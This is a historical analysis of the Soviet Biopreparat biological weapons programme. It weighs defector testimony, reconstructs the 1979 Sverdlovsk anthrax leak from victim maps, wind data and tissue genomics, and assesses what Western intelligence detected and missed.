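The estimates also measure different things. A reserve plant that makes pesticides all year is wholly civilian if judged by its output, but largely military if judged by why the state built it and paid to keep it ready. The category "cures and antidotes" is also ambiguous, because a vaccine against a weapons agent can protect the army that plans to use that agent. The drug business grew in the later 1980s, so a figure that is right for 1976 could be badly wrong for 1988.

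Davis does not explain how he reached his figure of 15%, which fits the main research institutes better than the factories. Rimmington's evidence includes business correspondence, where commercial work would naturally be more prominent. These uncertainties make little difference to how well the cover worked, because a site needed only enough real production to account for its staff, deliveries and tanks, and 15% might have been plenty.

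### How far to trust the witnesses

The best-known witnesses worked in different parts of Biopreparat. Pasechnik ran an institute. Serguei Popov was a research scientist who left for the West in 1992, the same year as Alibek. Igor Domaradskij helped plan the genetic research and never defected. Leitenberg and Zilinskas compared such accounts with Central Committee papers and declassified American and British documents, which is much safer than relying on any one memoir.

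Alibek's account of the organisation is well supported. Pasechnik told the British what Biopreparat was three years before Alibek defected, and Yeltsin later admitted that the programme had existed. Ovchinnikov's successor, who had no reason to help Alibek's case, also supported it. In the 2013 interview quoted by Zilinskas, he named a governing decree of 1973 and said that five Academy institutes, including his own, carried out the work. Alibek had already dated the decree to 1973 and listed four Academy institutes, including the successor's.

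Other witnesses confirm smaller points in Alibek's account. The interagency council he describes did exist, and in 1975 it approved Domaradskij's proposal to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Smithson cites Popov on the strict compartmentalization and on scientists' fear of what would happen if they quit. Alibek had tried to leave during his first months at Omutninsk. His father, a wounded war veteran, wrote to the defence minister to request a transfer for him, but the minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek.

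Alibek writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, while Davis gives hundreds of tons as the production capacity of each of at least nine sites. In Alibek's own account of the meeting with the colonels, the plants were to grow fresh material from stored cultures, which would be a strange plan if hundreds of tons were already in bunkers. A figure for capacity could easily have turned into a figure for stocks, though some stocks could certainly have existed.

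The sources also contradict each other about missiles. Alibek says that the 1988 meeting followed a decision to arm the SS-18, a large missile with several warheads, with biological weapons, and that nobody had considered using it this way before. Davis says that missiles with multiple warheads carrying plague were ready for launch before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of a finished missile warhead of any kind. Alibek may have described the plan accurately without knowing whether anyone carried it out, since he never saw the colonels again.

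Alibek also writes that by the late 1980s Biopreparat was developing a new weapon every year. Zilinskas lists 15 microbes that the second-generation programme turned into weapons over about two decades. Only eight of them were not already on his first-generation list, and four of those eight affect only livestock. Alibek may have been counting improved strains of old agents, which would bring the numbers closer. One of the eight is the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. Alibek says it proved too unstable to use, so he claims less about this agent than Zilinskas does.

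The most alarming reports concern hybrid viruses. Smithson, summarising what Alibek, Popov and others have revealed, writes that Soviet scientists combined smallpox with another virus and may also have combined it with Ebola. The director of Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, admitted only that his staff had done such work with vaccinia, the much milder relative of smallpox used in the vaccine. He had every reason to admit as little as possible. But the vaccinia work could also have been preparation for work on smallpox, or accounts of it could have become accounts of smallpox work as they passed between people who were not allowed to ask each other questions. Alibek acknowledges that some of the best scientists he met in the West doubted that anyone could alter viruses to make reliable weapons.

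Alibek ran laboratories and then a production site, and was second in command of Biopreparat for almost four years. He saw the cover identities, plants and paperwork first-hand, and much of what he says about them has been confirmed. On earlier events he often repeats what colleagues told him. One officer suggested to him that an outbreak of Q fever among German troops in Crimea in 1943 had been a Soviet attack, which Alibek says he could never check. Zilinskas thinks the wartime programme concentrated more on defence against natural disease. Alibek also wrote his book to persuade readers that Western defences were dangerously weak. That is a reason to treat his large numbers more cautiously than his descriptions of offices, but not to dismiss him.

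### What secrecy cost the programme

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and seldom meet expectations, however much a state spends. In her view, progress depends on people creating knowledge and passing it on, and hiding a programme hinders both. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*, a set of reviews of the book, she found that secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to focus on following correct procedures and even to fake results.

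Laboratory skills are hard to write down, so scientists learn them by watching colleagues and comparing failures. Soviet rules made this harder by stopping people from talking to the laboratory next door. They also let only a few trusted scientists travel abroad, which limited outside criticism. The unopened boxes at Berdsk are consistent with this, because Biopreparat had bought the equipment without having anyone on site who knew how to use it.

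Davis judged the programme's genetic engineering work "very successful". If he is right, secrecy did not stop the part of the programme that most needed new knowledge. The ISSF reviewer mentions the inefficiencies alongside Soviet output of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria, but that output is weaker evidence that the programme succeeded despite secrecy. The amount matches Alibek's disputed claim, and producing a familiar agent in bulk does not require much new science.

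A better objection is that Soviet science had many other problems, which makes it very hard to say how much of the Soviet delay came from secrecy. Lysenko had ruined genetics before Biopreparat existed, and factories throughout the economy falsified their production records. The Soviet nuclear programme still built its weapons, although Alibek says it was organised in much the same way and was just as secretive. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own account, the more open American biological programme, which operated before the treaty, also suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation.

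The compartments inside the programme hindered its scientists much more than the civilian cover did. The cover brought advantages, including foreign equipment, scientific journals and good graduates who might have refused an openly military job. People also got round the security rules. Alibek found that he learned more from officers during a smoking break than from a month of memos. Every such conversation was a breach of security that probably helped the work.

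The harm from secrecy is clearest in safety. In April 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a researcher at Vector, died after accidentally infecting himself with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Regulations banned circulating any accident report, even inside the programme. Managers at other sites received many urgent orders to improve their precautions and report on progress within ten days, but the orders didn't explain what had gone wrong. News of the death still spread through gossip. According to Alibek, managers had received similar unexplained warnings after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

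## The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 4 April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began falling ill with fever, coughing and shortness of breath. Those who died usually died within about three days. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and new cases appeared until mid-May. The Soviet government attributed the outbreak to bad meat, while American intelligence agencies blamed Compound 19, the Defence Ministry's biological site in the same part of the city.

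People can catch anthrax through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, the hardy dormant form of the bacterium. If infected meat caused the outbreak, the disease should have started in the gut, the victims should have shared suppliers, and animals should have sickened well before people. If spores had escaped into the air, the disease should have started in the chest, the victims should have been downwind at the same time, and animals and people should have fallen ill together. To test these explanations, outside investigators needed autopsy results and the victims' names and movements, most of which they could not get for thirteen years.

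### The Soviet account

In March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked what had happened. Soviet officials replied that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock, and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. That year, one Soviet journal reported tainted meat in two households but did not mention any deaths, and another described the conviction of two people for selling meat from sick animals.

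The full story came out only after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons, met four of the doctors involved in Moscow in 1986. Some of them repeated it to American specialists in 1988. According to their account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988), a meat-processing plant near the city sold contaminated bone meal as animal feed because fodder was short that winter. The feed went on sale on 25 March, and the first animal fell ill four days later. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. The doctors counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

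The doctors offered explanations for most of the odd details. Nearly a third of the intestinal cases were among workers at one ceramics factory, which the doctors said had received an infected carcass. Almost no children fell ill, supposedly because families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat.

The authorities had also acted as if the story were true. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, spent months seizing and testing meat with his colleagues. In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, he recalls that they all understood the explanation was "utter nonsense", because the pattern of cases pointed to a single airborne event. KGB agents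 took the medical records from his office. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, which may have led to more deaths.

Some of the official response made little sense if meat was the cause. In the district where most patients lived, fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and the city asphalted several dirt streets.

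### The American assessment of March 1980

In October 1979 the CIA heard rumours of an accident from a Soviet émigré, who spoke of 40 to 60 deaths, but the agency thought the evidence insufficient. In January 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt printed an anonymous report of an explosion at a military site and roughly a thousand deaths. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

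By mid-March the agencies had set out a joint view in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee judged that the disease was probably anthrax of the lungs and that it came from an accident at the military site. It argued that so many deaths implied more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would require, and it thought that a botched vaccine test or vaccine production could not explain the outbreak. It concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare programme there.

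The State Department dissented from that conclusion. It agreed that the accident was evidence that stocks of a weapons agent were involved, but saw too little evidence that the site was producing the agent at the time. The charge was still serious because the BWC's deadline for getting rid of such stocks had passed in 1975. But a forgotten or illegally retained stock would be much less significant than a working production line, and no one could tell from the deaths in the city which the Soviet Union had.

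The committee was right about the source, but some of the evidence circulating among the agencies was wrong. There had been no explosion. A CIA memorandum from about the same time treated the almost exclusive use of military forces against the outbreak as a sign of a weapons accident, but later investigators found that the military had played little or no part in the public health work. The argument from quantity was also weak, because nobody in Washington knew how many people had died or breathed in spores. An October 1981 report, summarised by Wampler and Blanton, was more cautious. It said the agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still held some anthrax for warfare, but considered an active programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible". This was close to what the State Department had said at the start.

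### Why the meat story seemed plausible

The CIA had asked Meselson to examine its evidence in 1980, and he was not convinced, mainly because of the timing. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days, yet people in Sverdlovsk were falling ill for six weeks. To him, this fit contaminated meat, which could be kept in a refrigerator and eaten later, better than a passing cloud of spores.

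American analysts had noticed the same problem. They suggested that the early victims had breathed in spores and the later ones had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud. But their informants had reported no intestinal cases, and Meselson took this as a reason to doubt the informants.

The outbreak described in the Soviet account also resembled earlier ones. A Soviet publication had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks in the Sverdlovsk region between 1956 and 1968. Contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio in 1952, and 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl had died in 1927, probably after eating sausage. Donald Ellis, an American physicist on an exchange visit to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, noticed nothing unusual.

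Meselson found one clue at the time. A Soviet veterinary journal had named some of the villages where animals died, and when he located them, he saw that four lay in a straight line. He thought this might be because a highway ran that way.

In his interview with Statecraft, Meselson says he had "no great belief" either way and was only reporting what the Soviet doctors had told him. His statements in the 1980s were less neutral. An American cable in the Meselson Archive records him telling the embassy in August 1986 that the Soviet scenario was plausible, and in his 1988 article he called it consistent with what was known from previous outbreaks. The front page of the same issue described the evidence for the American charges as largely discredited. According to Wampler and Blanton, Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

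Still, he kept asking to visit the city. Soviet officials called off a trip planned for 1983 after their forces shot down a Korean airliner, and turned down another request in 1986. State Department officials complained that year that he had not asked the Soviet doctors "tough questions". They had a point, but the evidence against his best argument was already public. Experiments on monkeys, published from 1956 onwards, had shown that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

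### Mapping the victims

In 1990 Russian newspapers began printing interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat story. By then, officials in Moscow were debating it in private. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee later expressed doubt. Meselson's team of American and Russian researchers started work in the city that June and returned in August 1993.

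Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Their co-author Olga Yampolskaya had treated victims in intensive care and was among the four doctors who gave Meselson the Soviet account in 1986.

Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that the government could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who was married to Meselson, directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The interviewers asked where each person had lived, worked and spent time before falling ill.

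The researchers checked the list against other evidence. It included all 61 legible names on graves in the cemetery's anthrax section, 41 of the 42 people whose autopsies had found anthrax, and 46 of the 48 deaths recorded in hospital lists. The researchers removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also had information on 11 survivors, for a total of 77 patients.

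They then mapped where the patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Three of the remaining six were a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs might have taken them there.

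The cases of five army reservists who neither lived nor usually worked in the area helped to date the release. The men were attending classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they inhaled the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime and no earlier than that Monday. The release could not have been later than Wednesday, when the first known patient fell ill.

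Archived reports from the city's airport gave the wind direction every three hours. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of that day. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the reports showed a wind from that direction.

Animals had died farther out along the same line, in six villages up to 50 km from the base. In Abramovo, the most distant, vets recorded the deaths of seven sheep and a cow. The first two sheep died on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill in the city, but under the Soviet account the animals should have fallen ill first. Some documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered in another village on 28 March and one that died on 3 April, but the team found no record that either animal was diagnosed with anthrax. Anthrax was native to the region, so an isolated earlier case would not be very surprising.

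Private meat sales seem unlikely to have produced this pattern, because the buyers would have had to work or live along a line running from a military laboratory in the direction of the wind on a single day. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site during the day on 2 April. If so, the longest incubation period among those who died was 43 days.

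The researchers could not explain why no patient was younger than 24, though they thought older people might be more susceptible. A Russian critic had objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the base. The researchers replied that a cloud widens as it thins, and that they did not know exactly where people inside the two compounds had been.

Estimates of the number of deaths vary. *The sepsis model*, a 2013 medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) mentions witnesses who put the deaths at about 105 and an article that put them at a thousand. The list, the graves and the autopsies match closely, so a civilian toll in the hundreds is very unlikely. The number of deaths inside Compound 19 is less certain because the team did no interviews there. The team certainly missed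 some survivors, since it found only 11 and the Soviet doctors' figures imply 32.

### What tissue and DNA could add

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept autopsy notes and preserved tissue from the outbreak. With Yampolskaya and an American colleague, they published their findings in 1993 as *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*. The victims consistently had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, and bleeding in the space between the lungs, as happens when anthrax is inhaled.

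In 1988 the Soviet doctors showed their American audience photographs of damaged intestines. The photographs were probably genuine, because inhaled anthrax spreads through the blood to most organs before it kills. An audience that saw mainly the intestines could easily have concluded that the infection began there. The chest tissue contradicted the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak before anyone had finished mapping the victims' locations, but it could not show where the spores had come from.

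The genetic evidence was harder to interpret. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) reported signs of several strains in material from 11 victims. BioWorld (1998) said this further weakened the case for rotten meat as the source, presumably because a mixture of strains is more likely to come from a laboratory than from a sick cow. That year Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general who had been a deputy director of the Sverdlovsk institute, cited the same finding to argue against a weapon, asking how a single bomb could have released four different strains.

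Both arguments relied on a result that later work weakened. The 1998 study had used one variable stretch of DNA to tell strains apart. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, including several scientists from that study, re-examined the samples in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (2008). They found the same rare mutation in every sample that had enough usable DNA, which pointed to one dominant strain from a group common in Europe and Asia.

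Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed nearly all of the anthrax bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims, although only about 1.2% of the DNA they read came from the bacterium. They found an ordinary natural strain closely related to two vaccine strains, one of them Russian. It showed no sign of genetic engineering or selection for drug resistance. Neither victim had a mixture of strains, but the researchers could not rule out mixtures in other victims.

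The strain was ordinary, so its genome alone cannot show whether it came from a cow or a weapons plant. The genome does show that, despite the investment in genetic engineering, the anthrax that escaped in 1979 was a conventional agent that the older programme could have produced.

### What the outbreak left hidden

The 1994 study established where the spores came from and when, but not what the people at Compound 19 were doing with them. Officials at the site had told Russian journalists that they were developing a better vaccine, which the treaty allows. In *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, The Moscow Times' report on the study, an American official said it was still an open issue whether the treaty had been formally violated.

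The amount released might have helped settle the question. Meselson and colleagues estimated it at less than a gram, which a defensive research laboratory could have had. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to 10 kilograms, which would have meant large-scale production. The calculations depended on how susceptible people are to inhaled anthrax, and nobody had good data on that.

The case that this was a weapons plant therefore depends mostly on testimony. Yeltsin told President George Bush in February 1992 that the accident had happened at a biological warfare installation. Alibek, who was not there in 1979, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Wampler and Blanton report that people involved in the programme later blamed maintenance staff for failing to replace a filter on a vent serving the production plant. The Soviet lies are also hard to explain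 if the work was legal, although an army might well lie about killing dozens of civilians in either case.

Yevstigneyev continued to deny it. In the 1998 interview he said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines and that nobody on the base had fallen ill. His computer model had pointed to sabotage by someone trying to discredit the institute. But the compensation list, which came from KGB records, includes five people who lived in Compound 19. Yevstigneyev also acknowledged that a workshop there had built copies of small American germ bombs, supposedly to study how to defend against them.

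Even a full confession about Compound 19 would have revealed little about Biopreparat. The compound was a military site, and foreign intelligence services had known about it for decades. Meselson recalls that a German wartime report listed it and that a CIA official gave him its exact coordinates before his cancelled trip. The leak gave Western governments good reason to suspect the Soviet army of breaking the treaty, but no particular reason to suspect a pesticide factory or an institute that said it worked on vaccines.

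The accident may also have pushed more of the work into the civilian network. According to Yeltsin, the head of the KGB had the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but the laboratories moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton write that the Soviet government set up a new facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to make up for the lost production. The facility belonged to Biopreparat, and American officials learned the full extent of the work there only after Kazakhstan became independent.

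## What Western intelligence saw and missed

For a time American analysts suspected Biopreparat's pesticide factory at Omutninsk. According to *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980), a Boston Globe report based on official sources, they had information in 1975, the year the BWC came into force, that the Soviet Union was enlarging its plants at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk instead of dismantling them. Officials thought the evidence, mostly from spy satellites, was inconclusive and did not raise it with Moscow, partly to protect détente. By March 1980 the intelligence agencies still suspected Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk but had ruled out Omutninsk.

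The analysts had cleared Omutninsk, the only one of the three sites with a civilian cover. It belonged to Biopreparat, while Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk belonged to the Defence Ministry. Beecher's sources gave no reason, but the plant really did make farm chemicals, so almost anything a satellite photographed there could have had an innocent explanation.

### Satellites, intercepts and informants

Smithson points out that few outward signs distinguish biological weapons sites from other laboratories and factories. A photograph could show that a factory was expanding, but not what it made or for whom. Satellites were more useful when something unusual happened, as at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but even then analysts went back to the images only after hearing rumours of an accident.

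Intercepted communications had also helped after the outbreak. Communications about Biopreparat's routine business would have been harder to interpret, because its staff used code words that could have passed for ordinary commercial talk.

Few informants had been inside a weapons site. The Defense Intelligence Agency drew on four Soviet informants for its March 1980 assessment of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, according to Smithson. The most important was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims and correctly reported that the symptoms did not match those caused by infected meat. The informants' accounts also included a loud bang at the military base, but there had been no explosion.

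Other evidence was just as ambiguous. Soviet tanks that Israel captured in 1973 could protect their crews from germs, chemicals and radiation, but an army would want that protection whether it planned to use such weapons or only feared them. American officials considered asking for neutral scientists to inspect the suspect sites. Beecher reported that some worried the Soviets would remove the evidence first and embarrass the United States, so the CIA was studying how quickly the Soviets could clean up the Sverdlovsk plant without outsiders noticing.

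Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whom the Federation of American Scientists quotes, call American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". They rate the intelligence from the 1980s only a little better. An unknown number of reports remain secret, so this judgement may be too harsh.

### The estimates of the 1980s

Some of the declassified estimates were surprisingly accurate. In January 1984, American agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had spent the past decade adding genetic engineering to its research on biological and chemical warfare (BCW) agents. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), which contains this estimate, was released in 2015 with the reasons for the conclusion blacked out.

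The analysts wrote that scientific evidence alone might never separate weapons research from drug development. The programme did not need distinctive factories or stores, and even inspectors on site might not detect a violation in time. The analysts concluded that "establishing intent would be a critical factor." The treaty's purpose test required them to judge intent, but they had no technical means of observing it.

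The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (November 1985) described how the programme was organised. Secret research institutes across the country would reportedly develop new agents and keep small seed cultures of them. When the military needed weapons, the institutes would send these cultures to selected plants of the Microbiological Industry, which normally made civilian products and could probably switch to producing agents in days to weeks.

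This describes Biopreparat and its mobilisation plants well, and it fits Alibek's figure of ten to fourteen days. The released text does not name Biopreparat, although the name may be under the redactions. The word "reportedly" suggests that the analysts learned of the arrangement from a person or a document, since no photograph could have shown which plants had a wartime role.

The agencies were less certain about the weapons themselves. They thought the Soviets might have prototypes of new agents for limited use but no large quantities. They inferred from the age of the programme and from published Soviet research that small tests could have begun by 1981, but no test data firmly linked the new agents to a testing site. In 1984 the agencies had written that the Soviets "can develop" a much broader range of agents, but in 1985 they wrote only that the Soviets "may in the future be able to"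 do so.

The analysts' caution about quantities was justified. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of conventional, genetically unmodified strains. The analysts were also right that Soviet biotechnology lagged behind the West overall but could catch up where the state concentrated its effort.

Identifying the institutes involved was much harder. The CIA counted more than 75 Soviet institutes and universities with programmes in genetic engineering or related research. A council under Yuri Ovchinnikov coordinated the work of more than 200 scientific institutions, which the analysts described as a civilian effort to produce medicines, fuels and food. The description was accurate but incomplete, because Ovchinnikov had also done more than any other scientist to win support for the weapons programme. Nothing in the released text suggests that the analysts knew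 this.

In a report of 23 December 1985, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Ronald Reagan publicly listed the BWC among the treaties the Soviet Union had violated. In August 1986, American intelligence agencies called the Soviet chemical and biological warfare programme the most comprehensive in the world, according to the CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program*.

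The public case concentrated on the army. The Defense Intelligence Agency's illustrated booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) said that the Defence Ministry had established and controlled the weapons plants. It attributed development of the weapons to the army's Chemical Troops, although the 15th Directorate was responsible for it, and presented the microbiological industry as a legitimate supplier of vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines. The booklet gave ordinary readers no reason to look beyond the military sites. The agency knew of the claim about convertible civilian plants because it had helped to prepare the secret memorandum of 1985, and it may have left the claim out to protect a source.

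### Nuclear blindness and the case for caution

Christopher Davis, a physician who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, blames Western governments for discovering so little for so long. Davis writes that after the United States renounced biological weapons and the treaty banned them, these governments moved or retired their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Nixon's speech had also given the impression that American germ weapons did not work, so it seemed unlikely that anyone else would want them. In 1979, a senior British policy official called the biological threat "nebulous" despite the outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

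Davis (2014) told a congressional committee in *The Elephant in the Room* that "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters, affected almost everyone in Allied diplomacy, intelligence and defence from 1972 to 1989. They saw nuclear weapons as the only serious threat and also as the answer to every other threat.

The loss of specialists explains fairly well what Western agencies missed in the 1970s. In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. This was probably a fair account of military opinion at the time, though Smithson calls it badly mistaken. According to Domaradskij, the Soviet high command had been thinking of closing the programme. The CIA's view became badly wrong once Moscow decided to expand the programme, and agencies that had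 just lost their specialists were poorly placed to notice the change.

Davis's explanation works less well for the 1980s, when Washington was formally accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty. In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the American television series *Frontline*, he says that by the middle to late 1980s his own colleagues firmly believed in a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons. Ignorance also doesn't explain the 1975 decision to keep quiet about the satellite evidence, since the officials involved had seen it and had other priorities. Davis joined the intelligence staff too late to witness the cuts of the 1970s, and he belonged to a group whose warnings others had doubted.

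The sceptics also had good reasons. The 1984 and 1985 estimates both cited "yellow rain", alleged toxin attacks in South-East Asia, as an established example of how hard such weapons are to detect. According to Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the Soviet Union never produced those toxins. The Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet repeated the yellow rain charge and said that an explosion had probably caused the Sverdlovsk leak and that hundreds of people had reportedly died. Outside scientists could not see the secret evidence and had no easy way to tell which of the government's claims to believe.

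Davis accepts that governments had to be very sure of their evidence before making a public accusation. Moscow could have used any mistake to discredit the rest of the case, and it had a veto in the Security Council. Caution about accusing the Soviet Union was therefore sensible for most of this period. But it did not justify getting rid of the people who understood biological weapons, and Davis's criticism of that decision is hard to answer, because ambiguous evidence needs more expert attention.

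### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. Some accounts put it in the summer, but Leitenberg and Davis, who helped to debrief him, both give October. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), the first published interview with him, says he defected on a business trip to Britain. France is much more likely, because Alibek had approved his trip to see an equipment maker there.

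Pasechnik told Urban that he was offered his own institute in Leningrad in 1975, when he was 38. He then spent five years struggling to get staff, equipment and a building. Nobody told him directly what the institute was for, and he worked it out from top-secret papers he received as director. From 1983 its staff did weapons research using harmless vaccine strains. The institute also had rooms for testing aerosols and a chamber for explosive tests. These would have been much harder to explain to a visitor than a fermenter.

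He also said he learned only after defecting that this work broke a treaty. The CISSM slides report the same claim from other Biopreparat scientists and note that *Pravda* announced the BWC's entry into force without printing the articles that set out the ban. But Alibek had heard of the treaty as a new recruit, and a director had more chances than a recruit to find out about it.

British and American officials questioned Pasechnik for several months. Davis says that colleagues from several fields took part and that the British brought in the Americans very early. Neither government has published the records, so it is not known exactly how they checked his answers. They could at least compare his answers with earlier intelligence, and his description of weapons work in nominally civilian institutes matched the American outline of 1985.

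Russia's admission in 1992 that the offensive research had taken place at several sites, including Leningrad, supported his account. When Urban visited the institute that December, the new director still denied that it had ever been directly involved in making biological weapons, but another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him.

The purpose of the weapons surprised Davis most. British analysts had argued about whether any Soviet programme was tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a whole war. The first message about Pasechnik's evidence said that a large part of the programme was strategic. Davis recalled that his "heart sank" as he read it. Pasechnik doubted that plague was much use in battle, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill, but he thought an attack on a city would spread panic across a country.

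Leitenberg later found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach most of the United States, so the American president had less to fear from these weapons than the word "strategic" suggested. The alarm was still not unreasonable, because the systems could reach Europe and Pasechnik was talking to the British.

Pasechnik also said that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Davis's estimate of at least 1.5 billion roubles over Biopreparat's first fifteen years works out at the same annual rate, but it may well come from Pasechnik, in which case it is not independent confirmation of his figure.

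The debriefers' papers went through Whitehall to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Davis told Frontline that Thatcher and President Bush had authorised a joint protest to Moscow by April 1990, about six months after Pasechnik arrived. The CIA condensed Pasechnik's account into a ten-page summary, and American officials gave the Soviets several versions of it. The British and American governments wanted to settle the matter quietly, and no British newspaper or magazine named Pasechnik until January 1993.

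According to the CISSM slides, a remark he made after defecting led the CIA to rediscover the false messages that the FBI and the Army had sent to Moscow about a continuing American programme. The agency then studied what the Soviets had believed after 1969.

### Alibek's arrival

By the time Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed, and Western governments wanted to know how large it had been and whether it had really stopped. Pasechnik had run one institute and knew about some of the others, but Alibek had been second in command of all of Biopreparat and could describe how research, reserve factories and the army's requirements fitted together. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that the weapons were stored at Defence Ministry facilities, which foreigners have never been able to inspect.

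The British and American governments already suspected that some of the work was continuing. On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that they were very concerned that parts of the programme were going on without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban, who obtained the letter, thought that Western intelligence might have recruited new sources inside Biopreparat. The CISSM slides mention another defector from Pasechnik's institute that year. Alibek therefore strengthened a suspicion that others had raised, and added detail to it. The two governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993.

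Smithson reports that the CIA and the Defense Department concluded he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year. Western visitors to Stepnogorsk later found an enormous production capacity, which supports his claims about how much the plants could have made, but not about how much they did make.

He described SS-18 warheads in his memoir but not in his debriefings, according to the CISSM slides, and American intelligence agencies do not believe that such a weapon existed. Debriefers would surely have asked a man in his position about missiles, so the omission is a good reason to doubt the claim.

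### Whether the network would have come to light anyway

One lesson in Leitenberg's slides is that, without verification, a state was able to cheat successfully for 18 years. American officials voiced suspicions in 1980 and made a formal charge in 1985, but they could not prove the charge, and it did not stop the programme.

The 1985 outline shows that Western agencies could learn how the network worked before any senior insider defected. They still needed someone who could tell them what particular institutes were for. Satellites could not show this, and foreigners had no right to enter the laboratories. Smithson argues that inspections can expose a hidden programme, because UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's among its civilian biological facilities after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had to admit the inspectors because it had lost the war, and nobody could have imposed such inspections on the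 Soviet Union in 1989.

The Soviet collapse would probably have exposed Biopreparat even without Pasechnik's defection. Biopreparat's money was running out, Kazakhstan inherited the plant at Stepnogorsk, and scientists such as Serguei Popov were leaving for the West by 1992. Discovery might have come only two or three years later. But Yeltsin might have admitted less, since by Leitenberg's account he made his admissions under American pressure, which relied heavily on what Pasechnik had said. If the Soviet Union had survived and no insider had left, American analysts could have gone many more years without being able to prove their largely correct description of the network.

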